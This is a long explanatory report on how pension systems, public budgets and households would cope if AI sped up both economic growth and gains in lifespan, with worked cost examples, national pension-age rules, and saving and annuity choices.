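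Shorter notice would not remove the other delay, which comes from exempting people who have already retired. If the pension age stayed at 65, these retirees would make up nearly nine in ten of the added pensioners after ten years and about seven in ten after twenty. A higher pension age cannot reduce their number, and neither can a divisor or coefficient that applies only to new pensions. These rules can offset the cost of existing retirees only by placing a larger burden on people still at work. Of the four countries, only Sweden has a rule that would automatically reduce pensions already in payment. This brake responds to the system's overall finances, so high wage growth could keep it from being triggered.

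Denmark itself would respond even less than the example suggests. Parliament has voted three times under the rule, for a pension age of 68 in 2030, 69 in 2035 and 70 in 2040. Each rise was a full year, the most the law allows. If ordinary gains in life expectancy already push each rise to that limit, a breakthrough can make the rises continue for longer but cannot speed them up.

Governments could change the law faster than the formula requires, but these limits exist because people need time to plan. A 64-year-old who has just learned that the pension starts at 72 may not have savings or a job that will last until then.

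### When the rules began to bite

Rules of this kind have a mixed record, even though the changes they required were small. Spain passed a law in 2013 that would have reduced new pensions as life expectancy rose, starting in 2019. After protests by pensioners, the government postponed it in 2018 and parliament repealed it in 2021. According to the European Central Bank, Spain's projected ageing costs for 2070 rose by 7 percentage points of GDP between the 2021 and 2024 projections, partly because reforms from 2011 and 2013 were reversed. Only some of the reversal concerned lifespans. Spain also went back to raising pensions fully in line with prices, which probably matters more.

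Slovakia abolished its link between pension age and life expectancy in 2019 and restored it three years later. The Netherlands raised its pension age by a full year for each year of added life, then cut this to eight months after unions campaigned against it. Italy was due to raise its pension age by three months in 2027, but its parliament spread the rise over two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, Sweden's brake cut pensions in 2010, 2011 and 2014. Sweden kept the rule, but parliament had already changed the formula to make the first cut smaller, and the government lowered pensioners' taxes, so taxpayers paid for part of the adjustment.

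Denmark's rule has held up best. On 22 May 2025, parliament voted 81 to 21 to raise the pension age to 70 from 2040 for people born after 1970. Fifteen years' notice probably helped, since nobody close to retirement lost anything. Yet Mette Frederiksen, then prime minister, had said in 2024 that the age should not keep rising automatically, and her party wanted a new system once the age reached 70. Denmark had also begun letting people with very long careers retire up to three years before the pension age, because a single age is harder on people who started work young or die early.

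Some opponents of automatic links to life expectancy accept that the links would reduce spending. AK Europa, which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, acknowledges that a link would eventually bring Austrian pension spending well below its current level. It would rather raise the age at which people actually stop working, through higher employment. Many Austrians retire before the statutory age, so this approach would improve the ratio of pensioners to workers. But once most people work until the statutory age, it can do little more, and further gains in lifespan would again raise the question of whether to adopt a link.

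Reversing reforms could both raise spending and make pensions less adequate, according to slides on the Commission's 2021 projections published by the trade union confederation ETUC. Ordinary legislation is no safer from reversal than automatic rules. In late 2025 the French parliament suspended a rise in the pension age from 62 to 64 that had become law two years earlier. Under an automatic rule, the pension age at least rises unless politicians act to stop it.

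None of these rules has had to raise the retirement age by more than about a year, or cut pensions by more than a few per cent, in any five-year period. A longevity breakthrough would require changes several times larger, while voters might still doubt that the gains in lifespan were real.

### The British review

Britain has no automatic rule. The Pensions Act 2014 requires the government to review the state pension age at least every six years, and the third review began in July 2025. The Department for Work and Pensions asked Suzy Morrissey, who is writing an independent report for it, to consider linking the pension age to life expectancy and to consider other countries' experience with automatic rules. In her call for evidence, *Independent Report on State Pension age*, Morrissey describes her task as recommending a framework that ministers can use for future decisions. The Government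 Actuary will separately examine the latest life expectancy projections, according to the *Third State Pension age review* (2025).

In its submission, *Third State Pension age review independent report call for evidence* (2025), the charity Age UK told Morrissey that life expectancy has not clearly risen since the pandemic. Death rates in England and Wales have since reached record lows. In any case, stalled life expectancy is a better argument against raising the pension age early than against linking it to life expectancy, because a link would leave the age unchanged.

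Under present law, the UK state pension age rises from 66 to 67 between 2026 and 2028, and to 68 between 2044 and 2046 (Jones, *Rise in state pension age set to be brought forward*, 2026). The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal watchdog, assumes that it will reach 68 earlier, between 2037 and 2039. That would save £6 billion a year and affect about five million people, according to Professional Paraplanner's *Millions could be forced to work longer under state pension plans* (2026). The official forecast therefore includes savings from the earlier date, which ministers have not adopted. In an answer in UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026), they attribute that date to the previous government and say the review will be their first chance to consider it.

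The rule for raising the pension each year affects the budget more than this change of date does. In July 2026 the Office projected that state pension spending would grow from 5% of GDP to about 9% by 2075–76 under the "triple lock", which raises pensions by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%. It projected about 7% if pensions rose only with average earnings (Pensions Age, *State pension spending set to reach 9% of GDP in 50 years*). Those projections predate the reformed triple lock that Curry (2026) discusses in *PPI*. He expects private pensions to play a bigger role as a result of the reform.

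Notice periods limit Britain too. The government must give at least ten years' warning of a change, according to Which?'s *Take charge of your retirement planning*, so a rise in 2037 would need confirmation by 2027. The review does not have to report until the end of March 2029, and ministers told the House of Lords in October that they had made no decisions, according to UK Parliament's *Workplace Pensions* (2026). If they wait until then, the earliest rise to 68 would be in 2039, and the government would need another review or a new law to respond to evidence of an AI breakthrough that arrived a year later.

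## How AI's effects on growth, wages and interest rates change the bill

The cost estimates so far are based on output, wages and interest rates staying roughly on their present course. An AI able to add years to life after 65 would probably change all three. Faster growth would provide more income to pay pensions from, but most state pensions get their money from wages, and little of the extra income may go to wages. Higher interest rates would make a lifelong income cheaper to fund, but they would also reduce the value of the bonds that many schemes and insurers hold.

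### Growth and the US budget

In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) use one budget model to weigh longer lives against faster growth. They find that a once-in-a-generation productivity gain could cut the annual US deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036. Bove (2026) puts the saving at $2.2 trillion in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*.

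Pringle (2026), in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way*, reports that five side effects of AI could together offset between half and two-thirds of the improvement it brings to US public finances. People would live longer and draw more old-age benefits. Some workers would lose their jobs and need support. Income would move from wages to profits, which the US taxes less. Interest on the national debt would rise, and an AI arms race could push up defence spending.

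Longer lives seem to account for a small part of the total offset. In a highly disruptive scenario, according to Bove, the United States would have 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036. The Budget Lab at Yale puts the average value of retirement benefits at $42,000 a year, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). At that rate, the extra pensioners would cost about $126 billion a year, before any growth in benefits over the decade. That is around 0.3% of GDP and roughly a tenth of the offset. The earlier Brookings simulation by Harris and colleagues gave a similar figure, 0.4% of GDP in 2034, for death rates falling by 3% a year.

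Higher interest costs add only about $60 billion a year by 2036, and defence about $350 billion over the decade. Most of the offset must therefore come from the shift towards lightly taxed income and from the labour market, where about 6 million fewer people work in the disruptive scenario.

However, a ten-year budget ending in 2036 overstates how much faster growth would offset the cost of longer lives, because it counts a full decade of that growth but leaves out most of the extra pension payments, which come decades later.

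In a model described in the Washington Examiner, the budget worsens even over ten years, because higher productivity raises interest rates and health care prices so much that the extra spending exceeds the extra tax revenue. This model differs from the one by Harris and colleagues mainly on health care, where they think AI could remove a lot of waste.

### Why wage-linked pensions gain little from growth

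If AI doubled both wages and state pensions, workers would be richer but the pensions they pay for would cost twice as much, so the contribution rate in the pay-as-you-go equation would not change. A breakthrough would still raise that rate from 22% to 33% in the 45-year example.

American pensions rise with wages until retirement and only with prices after that. Faster productivity growth therefore quickly raises benefits for new retirees, as Boccia (2026) warns in *An AI Tax Boom Could Curtail America's Debt. But Not Solve It*. Total pension spending still grows more slowly than wages, because existing retirees don't get this increase.

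This lag can save a pension system a lot of money. Suppose everyone in the 45-year example starts with a pension of half the average wage, which then rises only with prices, and that wages grow 1% a year faster than prices. With 20 years of retirement, the contribution rate is 20.1%. A breakthrough that lengthens retirement to 30 years raises it to 28.8%. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual wage growth, the rate falls to 26.8%, reversing a little under a quarter of the increase.

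Wages would have to grow 3.7% a year faster than prices for three decades to offset the full cost of longer lives. This would work by letting the oldest pensioners' incomes fall far behind everyone else's. A pension that began at half the average wage and rose only with prices would be worth a sixth of the average wage by the time the pensioner was 95.

The Congressional Budget Office, which makes the official US budget forecasts, expects federal debt to reach 175% of GDP in thirty years. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that adding half a percentage point a year to productivity growth would lower that figure by 39 percentage points. Of those 39 points, 30 come from benefits and public services growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from higher tax revenue relative to GDP. They doubt that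 voters would accept such slow growth in benefits and services. Since Congress has usually kept taxes and most non-pension spending fairly stable as shares of GDP, they call the improvement at least partly illusory.

### Who receives the extra income

The 39-point estimate assumes that every income rises by the same proportion. Dynan and colleagues compare it with three less even outcomes. None of the four scenarios accounts for people living longer.

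| Scenario | GDP after 30 years | Who gets the extra income | Fewer workers | Fall in federal debt (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | +16% | Everyone, in proportion | None | 39 |
| Growth for top earners | +16% | Richest fifth | None | 49 |
| Growth with job losses | +16% | Richest fifth | 2% | 49 |
| Growth for capital owners | +35% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 6% | 49 |

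Federal debt falls further when the gains go to the richest fifth, because they pay higher rates of income tax. Social Security does worse in that case, because its payroll tax applies only to earnings below a yearly maximum and so misses much of a rise in top salaries. The same growth could therefore improve the federal budget while leaving Social Security short of money.

Congress intended its 1983 reform to keep Social Security solvent for 75 years. The Roosevelt Institute's *1983 v 2032* names wage inequality as one of two main reasons the reform fell short.

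If capital owners receive all the gains, the economy is a third larger after thirty years, but wages are no higher than they would have been and there are 6% fewer workers to tax. The payroll that finances state pensions shrinks by up to 6%, or less if the people who lose their jobs were low-paid. Other taxes still raise some revenue, and debt falls by 49% of GDP. It would fall by 94% if growth were the same but the gains were shared between capital and labour within the richest fifth.

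The shift could also come much sooner. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models the US economy up to 2030. In the model, AI takes over some tasks in office and professional jobs, and the people it displaces have to look for other work. The table compares the results with an economy without AI, in which labour receives 60% of income. The last column is calculated from the pay-as-you-go equation, assuming that pensions rise with the average wage.

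| Scenario in 2030 | GDP | Average wage | Total labour income | Labour's share of income | Rise in contribution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | +0.7% | +0.6% | 59.4% | 0.1% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | +2.1% | +1.4% | 56.1% | 0.7% |
| Extreme | +32.4% | +9.7% | +0.5% | 45.2% | 9% |

In the extreme scenario, output is almost a third higher, but total wages are only 0.5% higher. The average wage rises by 9.7%, but unemployment reaches 11.9%, so fewer people earn it. Pensions linked to the average wage would also rise by 9.7%, much faster than the total wages that pay for them. In the 45-year example, the contribution rate would go from 22.2% to about 24.3%, even if lifespans did not increase.

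Job losses directly raise the contribution rate, because they remove contributors while pensions continue. A falling labour share does not by itself raise the rate, because if every worker kept their job and wages grew more slowly than profits, wage-linked pensions would grow more slowly too. The state pension would not share in most of the new income.

AI's effect on the wider federal budget depends heavily on employment, according to modelling by the Budget Lab. The Lab assumed productivity growth of 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. Without an AI boom, it forecasts that federal debt will be 118% of GDP in 2035. With the boom, debt would be about 100% if displaced workers found new jobs, 108% if many left the labour force and received modest benefits, and 112% if their benefits were as generous as a retirement pension. Debt is lower than the forecast in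 all three cases, but job losses can cut the improvement by two-thirds.

A larger economy is harder to tax when labour's share of income falls. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports a later Budget Lab estimate for such a case, with GDP growing by 3.3% a year. Federal revenue in 2030 would be $216 billion higher, about a tenth of that year's expected deficit. Governments could tax capital more heavily, but under present law much of the new income would not be taxed to fund pensions.

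### AI and longer lives pull interest rates in opposite directions

A large enough rise in the discount rate could cancel the cost of longer lives. But even if AI raised rates, longer lives might keep them from staying high.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, studies the effects of more productive AI and longer lives in a general-equilibrium model of workers and retirees, in which wages, saving and interest rates all adjust to one another. When AI becomes more productive, firms want to invest more in it and compete for the available savings, which raises the return savers receive. When people expect to live longer, workers save more for retirement. With more savings available for the same investment opportunities, the return falls.

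Yango gives the AI and longevity shocks the same size, a standard deviation of 1%. The AI shock raises the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) by about 0.08% of its usual level, and the longevity shock lowers it by about 0.2%. The AI shock would therefore have to be roughly two and a half times as large as the longevity shock to keep rates where they were.

That ratio is only a rough guide, because nobody knows how large the two shocks would be. Retirees in the model also have no state pension and live on savings, including what others in their generation leave at death. People with a generous state pension would have less reason to save more, so the model may exaggerate how far longer lives would lower interest rates in countries like Italy or France. Longer lives also lower rates only once workers expect to live longer and change their plans.

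The direction of this effect is better established than its size. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026) uses a much more detailed model of the world economy and finds that ageing produces a glut of capital and very low returns in the long run. Falling birth rates cause part of that ageing, but they would still push interest rates down while AI pushed them up.

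In Yango's model, wages rise after both shocks because workers have more capital to work with. A 10% increase in AI capital raises output by 1.4% but wages by only 0.35%, and labour's share of income falls by about 1%. This pattern holds as long as firms can replace labour with AI fairly easily but not too easily. If AI and labour were close substitutes, wages would fall as well.

### How large a rise would cancel the cost

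In the Gompertz example, a breakthrough adds 32% to the cost of a level pension, but a rise in the discount rate from 3% to 5.2% would offset the increase. A rise to 3.9% would be enough to offset the added cost of the fast gain, and a rise to 3.4% would be enough for the slow gain.

Dynan and colleagues follow the CBO in assuming that interest rates rise by about as much as yearly productivity growth does, or half a percentage point in most of their scenarios and one point in the most extreme. Korinek and colleagues estimate that the net return on capital would rise from 6.5% to 7.0% in their "substantial" scenario and to 8.3% in their "extreme" one. The table shows how much a breakthrough would add to the cost of the pension if the discount rate rose by these amounts.

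| Discount rate after the rise | Scenario with a rise of this size | Added cost of the pension |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | No change | 32% |
| 3.5% | Dynan, shared growth; Korinek, substantial | 24% |
| 4.0% | Dynan, growth for capital owners | 16% |
| 4.8% | Korinek, extreme | 5% |
| 5.2% | Break-even | None |

Even the extreme scenario, in which the economy grows by 15% a year, falls slightly short. Government bond yields might also rise by less than the return on capital. But Korinek and colleagues leave out the effect of expected growth on saving, which they think could raise returns substantially. None of these figures allows for the extra saving that longer lives would bring.

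A rise in the discount rate lowers the cost of pensions that increase with prices only if it exceeds any rise in inflation. If inflation accounted for all of it, the pensions would rise faster too and nothing would be saved. For a pension that increases by 2% a year with prices, the discount rate has to go from 3% to 5.5% while inflation stays the same. For pensions linked to wages, a rise in rates that only matches the rise in wage growth saves nothing.

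Higher rates also make government debt more expensive. US federal debt is about 101% of GDP, so a rise of 2.2 percentage points would eventually add more than 2% of GDP a year in interest, compared with the 1.6% of GDP that the fast gain might add to the deficit in 2044. A rate rise large enough to rescue private pension funds could therefore leave the state less able to pay its own pensions.

Workers could lose as well. When Korinek and colleagues assume that investors are slow to supply new capital, the return in the extreme scenario rises to 10.3% and the average wage is 9% lower than it would have been without AI. When capital is plentiful, the return stays at 6.5% and the average wage is 30% higher. Funded pensions would therefore get more relief if capital were slow to arrive, but pensions paid from wages would be worse off.

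### Why a well-hedged fund gets only part of the relief

Many pension funds and insurers buy bonds whose payments match the pensions they expect to pay. This protects them when interest rates fall, because the bonds gain value as the pensions become more expensive. But the bonds lose value when rates rise.

Suppose a fund owes a 65-year-old 20,000 a year and holds bonds that will pay exactly the pension payments expected under the old lifespan forecast. The pension and the bonds are each worth 288,000. A second fund owes the same pension but holds 288,000 in cash.

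| Situation | Assets | Cost of the pension | Funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 288,000 | 288,000 | 100% |
| Breakthrough, rates stay at 3% | 288,000 | 381,000 | 76% |
| Breakthrough, rates rise to 5.2%, matched bonds | 233,000 | 288,000 | 81% |
| Breakthrough, rates rise to 5.2%, cash | 288,000 | 288,000 | 100% |

The matched bonds still make every payment the fund bought them for, but they do not cover the added years, which the fund has to pay for separately. At the higher rate, those years cost about 56,000 instead of 93,000. Even so, the funding ratio improves by only five points, while the cash fund avoids the whole loss.

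British schemes are close to the matched case. The Pension Protection Fund estimates that a small change in yields moves their assets and liabilities by the same percentage, so higher rates would do little to repair a deficit caused by longer lives. A scheme that held mostly shares could do better if AI raised profits, though higher interest rates would reduce what investors would pay for them. Dropping the interest-rate hedge in the hope of an AI boom would be a gamble, since a longevity breakthrough that increased saving more than investment would lower rates, and an unhedged fund would then lose from both longer lives and lower rates.

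### When growth would pay for longer lives

A reasonable test is whether workers could pay for the longer retirements and still take home as much as they would have without AI. In the 45-year example, raising the contribution rate from 22% to 33% reduces the share of wages a worker keeps from 78% to 67%, so wages would have to be 17% higher to make up the difference. The fast gain would require wages to be 5% higher, and the slow gain about 1.5%.

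The next table shows how much of this is needed at each stage of a breakthrough if the pension age stays at 65 and pensions keep up with wages. The last column gives the rise in income in Dynan and colleagues' scenario where everyone shares in the growth.

| Years since the breakthrough began | Contribution rate | Wage gain needed | Income gain with shared growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5% | 5% |
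| 20 | 31% | 13% | 10% |
| 30 | 33% | 17% | 16% |

An extra half point of productivity growth a year would come close to covering the cost of a breakthrough in lifespan. Pensioners would have ten more years of retirement with no cut to their pensions, but this would use up nearly all of what workers gained from AI. Workers would be about as well off as without AI, and almost nothing would be left for other public services. A slow or fast gain in lifespan would leave much more.

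The result depends on wages rising with output. If the gains go only to capital owners, wages don't rise and 6% of workers lose their jobs, so the contribution rate climbs to about 35%. A worker who kept their job would take home 17% less than without AI, even though the economy would be a third larger. The country could easily afford the pensions, but a payroll tax could not collect the money because it does not tax capital income.

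The outcome also depends on when AI-driven growth begins relative to the medical breakthrough. If growth began ten years after the breakthrough, take-home pay would be about 5% lower after ten years and 7% lower after twenty than it would be without AI. The economy would keep growing, but people who worked through those decades would not recover the lost pay.

Growth that came before the gains in lifespan would help only if somebody saved the proceeds. A government could use them to reduce its debt, and an employer to build a surplus. Judging by the US record since the 1960s, Congress would more likely spend the money or cut taxes. Wage-linked pensions would also have risen by the time there were more pensioners.

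Growth may come before gains in lifespan, because new drugs take years to pass their trials, while Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios diverge mainly after 2027. Yet a boom was hard to see in the data for early 2026. US output per hour grew by about 2.5% over the four quarters to March, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. But total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy uses its labour and capital, grew by only 0.07% after adjusting for how intensively firms were using both.

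If an existing drug turned out to slow ageing, people could start living longer before AI produced an economic boom. The drug would need no new factories or data centres, and doctors could prescribe it within a few years of a convincing trial. Actuaries might then raise their lifespan forecasts while wages and interest rates were still close to today's levels, and pension funds would have to record nearly the full cost of the extra years of payments.

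## How households would save, work and buy annuities when lives lengthen

People who expect to live longer can save more, retire later, spend less each year or buy an annuity. Economists study these choices with the life-cycle model, in which people earn for only part of their lives and try to keep their spending steady throughout. After a sudden gain in lifespan, young workers in the model can adjust fairly easily, but people who have already retired have few options.

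### Why the loss depends on age

Suppose someone starts work at 20, earns the same amount every year until 65 and expects to die at 85. If savings earn no interest, 45 years of earnings have to cover 65 years of spending, so this person must save 31% of earnings. If retirement lasts 30 years instead of 20, the saving rate rises to 40%.

Those rates assume that the worker knows from the start how long retirement will last. The next table shows how much the same person must cut spending if they learn partway through life that they will live to 95. It assumes that they still retire at 65 and have no state pension. A state pension would soften the cuts because it would keep paying for the extra years.

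| Age at discovery | Cut in yearly spending, no interest | Cut in yearly spending, 3% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14% | 5% |
| 50 | 22% | 12% |
| 70 | 40% | 31% |

A 25-year-old can spread the cost of ten more years of life over the rest of their lifetime, and their early savings have decades to earn interest. A 70-year-old who has saved enough for 15 years has to make the money last for 25.

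Anyone still at work could avoid the cut altogether by retiring later. Without interest, that would take 6.9 more years of work, the same as the rise in pension age that balanced the pay-as-you-go system in the earlier example. With 3% interest, it would take 4.4 years. The 70-year-old would have to find a new job and, without interest, keep it for 6.9 years at the old wage or nearly 14 years at half that wage.

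### How long people expect to live

The model assumes that people know their chances of survival, but many may not. Tim Pitney of TIAA, an American retirement provider, believes workers tend to plan around life expectancy at birth, which is about 78. He says someone who has reached 65 can expect to live to 87 or 88, as Randall (2026) reports in *Clients fear outliving savings as AI and longevity upend retirement math*. In the Gompertz example, a 65-year-old whose money lasts until 78 has a 77% chance of outliving it. After a breakthrough, the chance would be 92%.

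A July 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults by TIAA, which sells annuities, found that 53% were most concerned about outliving their savings and 21% about spending too little. Asked how AI would affect their retirement costs, 27% expected expensive new treatments to raise them, 22% expected AI to lower them, and 32% did not know. The published results don't include people's estimates of their own lifespans, so they can't show how common Pitney's mistake is.

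Some retirees make the opposite mistake and spend too slowly. Many Australians withdraw only the legal minimum from their retirement accounts, as if they expected to live far longer than most of them will.

### Why people might not work proportionally longer

If people kept dividing their lives between work and retirement in the same proportions, living ten years longer would mean working about seven years longer. *A Theory of Retirement* (Bloom, Canning and Moore, 2007) explains why they might choose a smaller increase. In its model, work becomes harder as health declines, and people retire when another year's wages are no longer worth the effort. Although ill health starts later in proportion to lifespan, the retirement age rises by a smaller proportion.

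The main reason is compound interest. A longer career gives savings more time to grow, which makes people wealthier, and they use part of that wealth to fund more leisure. The same effect explains why people in the example work 4.4 extra years with 3% interest, compared with 6.9 without it.

Bloom and colleagues conclude that governments should respond to longer lives only by raising the pension age, and could even lower contribution rates and increase benefits. That advice depends on interest and wage growth, so it suits funded pensions better than pay-as-you-go ones.

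*The Effect of Improvements in Health and Longevity on Optimal Retirement* concludes that people who live longer would save a smaller share of their income. The IFoA's *Longevity Bulletin* instead describes people saving more when they expect to live longer and can't count on a large family for support. Savings, investment and other productive assets per worker have more than doubled in South Korea since 1970, but smaller families explain part of that rise, so it doesn't settle whether longer lives raise or lower saving. The prediction of lower saving assumes that everyone can buy fairly priced annuities, and people without them have more reason to build up a reserve.

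Higher incomes also encourage earlier retirement. About 80% of American men aged 65 and over were in the labour force in 1850, but less than 20% were by 2000. *Optimal Retirement with Increasing Longevity* (Bloom, Canning and Moore, 2014) fits a model to US data and finds that, over the last century, rising incomes lowered the retirement age by more than longer lives raised it. If wages keep growing as fast as they did then, the model predicts that people will want to retire even earlier. An AI boom that raised wages along with lifespans could therefore leave workers unwilling to accept the later pension age that state finances would need. Workers whose wages stagnated would not have this reason to retire early.

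Longer lives may also have encouraged earlier retirement more directly. *Mortality Change, the Uncertainty Effect, and Retirement* (Kalemli-Ozcan and Weil, 2002) cites research showing that a 55-year-old American man around 1900 had only a 21.5% chance of retiring before he died. It made little sense for him to save for a retirement he would probably never see, so his best plan was to work until death. As survival into old age became more certain, saving for retirement became worthwhile. Kalemli-Ozcan and Weil call this the uncertainty effect. In their simulation of the twentieth century, it more than outweighed the "horizon effect", the need to work longer to pay for a longer life.

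The uncertainty effect is unlikely to be as strong again, because most people in rich countries already reach retirement age. Among American men who reached 20, the standard deviation of the age at death fell from 18.1 years in 1900 to 14.2 in 2000, but forecasters expected it to rise to 15.4 by 2050. A drug that slowed ageing could widen the spread much further. In the Gompertz example, the middle 80% of deaths among people now aged 65 span about 25 years. Halving the speed of ageing would stretch that to 42 years, from about age 73 to age 115. People with no annuity would find it much harder to know when they could afford to retire.

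Kalemli-Ozcan and Weil also find that when people do have annuities, better survival after retirement age makes them retire later, though the change can be small. In one version of the model, doubling adult life expectancy from 50 to 100 years raises years worked only from 22 to 25. Savings in that version earn 6% a year, so the result understates the extra work people would need at lower interest rates.

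### Whether the added years would be healthy enough for work

A 65-year-old American could expect 13.9 years free of disability in 1999, up from 12.3 in 1982, according to estimates cited by Bloom and colleagues. The expected years with a disability fell from 4.6 to 3.8. The average 65-year-old therefore had about twice the 6.9 healthy years that the zero-interest example requires, before any breakthrough.

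That average hides people who are already too ill to work at 60. People without a disability may still be unable to do a demanding job, and most people retire before they become severely disabled. The trend is also disputed. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) finds that the share of life spent in good health has stayed roughly constant as lives have lengthened, so people spend more years in poor health. Its measure counts milder illness as well as disability, which may explain some of the difference.

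How much longer people could work would depend heavily on the kind of treatment. Medicine that kept frail people alive longer would add years of retirement but very few years of work. If a drug halved the speed of ageing from 65 and health declined in step with the rise in death rates, a 72-year-old would be about as healthy as someone of 68 or 69 is today. Working until 72 would then be realistic for many more people.

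Evidence on the diabetes drug metformin suggests that a drug against ageing might still add some unhealthy years. Using results from 41,204 older men with diabetes, Scott and colleagues estimate that starting metformin at 75 would add about three years or more to life expectancy, but only 1.7 to 2.5 healthy years. These figures may not hold for people without diabetes, and a drug started at 75 would come too late to lengthen most careers.

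People place a high value on healthy years whether or not they work in them. Scott and colleagues estimate that Americans aged 60 would be willing to pay about $258,000 for an extra year of life with no improvement in health, and $537,000 for an extra healthy year with no change in lifespan. Slowing ageing enough to add one year of life is worth $379,000, more than the extra year alone, because it also improves health in the years before. For the United States as a whole, including people not yet born, slowing ageing enough to add one year is worth $38 trillion, and slowing it enough to add ten years is worth $367 trillion.

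In an earlier study, from 2013, Goldman and colleagues valued 2.2 added years of life at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51. Scott and colleagues still get $21 trillion after adjusting their own estimate to similar assumptions. They attribute the remaining gap to Goldman's assumption that ageing would slow gradually instead of all at once. The threefold gap shows how uncertain the totals are.

Even so, the value of an added year far exceeds its pension cost. In the Gompertz example, the slow gain adds about 10,000 to the cost of a pension of 20,000 a year, a small fraction of the $379,000 that a 60-year-old would pay for it. But the $379,000 is mainly the value of time and health, which people can't use to pay rent or pension contributions. Better health wouldn't necessarily cut medical bills either. *Economic effects of healthy ageing* (2023) points out that many treatments are worth their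 cost without saving money.

### Jobs for people in their late sixties and seventies

AI could make it easier or harder for healthy older people to stay employed. *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (Pizzinelli and Tavares, 2025) sorts American jobs by how much of the work AI could do and how likely employers are to keep a human in charge. Lawyers and legal assistants, for example, do similar tasks that AI could perform, but clients are less willing to let AI replace a lawyer's judgement than an assistant's work.

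Workers aged 55 and over are more likely than younger people with the same education to hold jobs in which AI is likely to assist them. Those jobs suit long careers because they pay better, involve less physical effort and more often allow people to work from home. However, they are more stressful, and people without a college education are far less likely to have them. Classifying these jobs as ones AI would assist also depends on employers wanting human supervision. Older workers would lose much of their advantage if AI systems could do the work reliably without it.

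Older people who do lose their jobs take longer to find new ones. In US data for 2010–2019, unemployed college-educated men aged 55 to 69 had an 18% chance of finding work each month, compared with 27% for men aged 21 to 34. At those rates, the average search lasts 5.6 months for the older group and 3.7 months for the younger. According to the IFoA's bulletin, employers also provide much less training to workers over 50.

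The 50-year-old who plans to work until 72 is at particular risk, because earlier waves of automation did lasting harm to workers in mid-career. Among American men born between 1935 and 1944, manufacturing's share of employment fell by more than 7 percentage points between 1980 and 2000, while the share in lower-paid industries rose by about 9 points. Men born twenty years later mostly moved into better-paid industries. If AI had a similar effect, many people in their fifties would lose earnings just as they learned they had ten more years of life to pay for.

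### Saving when the trend itself is uncertain

The simple life-cycle model covers individual longevity risk but not systematic longevity risk. *Longevity Risk, Retirement Savings and Financial Innovation*, by Cocco and Gomes, adds the systematic risk. In their model, people can protect themselves by retiring later or by holding assets that pay more when lives turn out longer than forecast. *Longevity Risk and Retirement Savings*, another version of the study, reports substantial benefits from such assets when the risk matches official US and British projections.

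The study uses the Lee-Carter method, which assigns almost no probability to a sudden breakthrough, so it probably understates the value of protection. Ordinary savers have almost no way to buy the assets that provide it. Retiring later is therefore the main protection most people have, but it is difficult for those who have already stopped working.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Life Insurance Decision in Mean-Variance DC Management with Mortality Improvements*, study how workers with a defined contribution account should invest and insure themselves as death rates fall. Their example is an American man who joins a plan at 22 and retires at 67. Because he is more likely to survive his working years, the expected value of his future contributions rises. His best strategy is to buy more life insurance in early adulthood, when his family would lose the most future income if he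 died, and less from mid-career onwards.

The effect on the worker's investments is small and its direction is unclear. The paper's summary recommends a less risky strategy, but in its numerical results he buys more shares in nearly every period. The model also stops at retirement, so it doesn't cover the risk that he outlives his account. Its clearest implication is for insurers, who will have less of the business that offsets their losses on annuities if older workers buy less life cover.

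### Why annuities make sense and few people buy them

Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, gave the standard argument for annuities. Someone who doesn't want to leave an inheritance gets nothing from money left over at death. An annuity buyer gives up that money in return for a share of what other buyers leave when they die.

This share makes an annuity pay more than ordinary savings at the same interest rate. In the Gompertz example, 1.05% of 65-year-olds die within a year, so a pool that invests at 3% can credit its survivors with about 4.1%. At 85, when 7.5% die within a year, it can credit them with about 11.4%. Someone without heirs should therefore put all their savings into annuities. Bommier and Le Grand (2014) cite estimates that people would give up to 25% of their wealth at retirement for access to a perfect annuity market.

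*Annuities and Individual Welfare* lists the strong assumptions that Yaari's conclusion needs: the date of death is the only uncertainty, the buyer does not want to leave a bequest, the price is actuarially fair, and people value each year's spending separately from every other year's. Real buyers pay for the insurer's costs and profit, and many want to leave money to their children. Most retirees also have a state pension, which already pays for life.

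Illness is a less obvious reason to avoid annuities. In *Optimal Annuitization with Stochastic Mortality and Correlated Medical Costs*, Reichling and Smetters (2015) consider people whose life expectancy can fall suddenly because of poor health. The remaining payments on their annuity are then worth less, just when they may need money for a nursing home. Reichling and Smetters find that most households should own no annuities and that many should hold a negative amount. *Life cycle insurance, bequest motives and annuity loads* (2023) explains that buying an annuity is like selling life insurance, so holding a negative amount in effect means buying life insurance.

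An expensive anti-ageing drug would weaken this objection. People who took it would have higher medical costs and live longer, so their annuity would become more valuable when their expenses rose, although the annuity still couldn't pay a large bill upfront.

A breakthrough would also reduce what survivors gain from pooling their savings. With death rates 69% lower, the pool could credit an 85-year-old with a return of only about 5.6%, instead of 11.4%. But if slower ageing made lifespans less predictable, people would have more reason to pool, even at that lower return.

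### Buying before the price rises

The best time to buy an annuity would be just before insurers recognised a breakthrough in lifespan. A 65-year-old could then pay 288,000 for an income of 20,000 a year, which would cost 381,000 once prices reflected the longer lifespan. Pitney told Randall that an annuity is unaffected by what AI does. That is true of the promised payments as long as the insurer remains solvent, but if the payments are fixed, inflation could still reduce what they buy over the added years.

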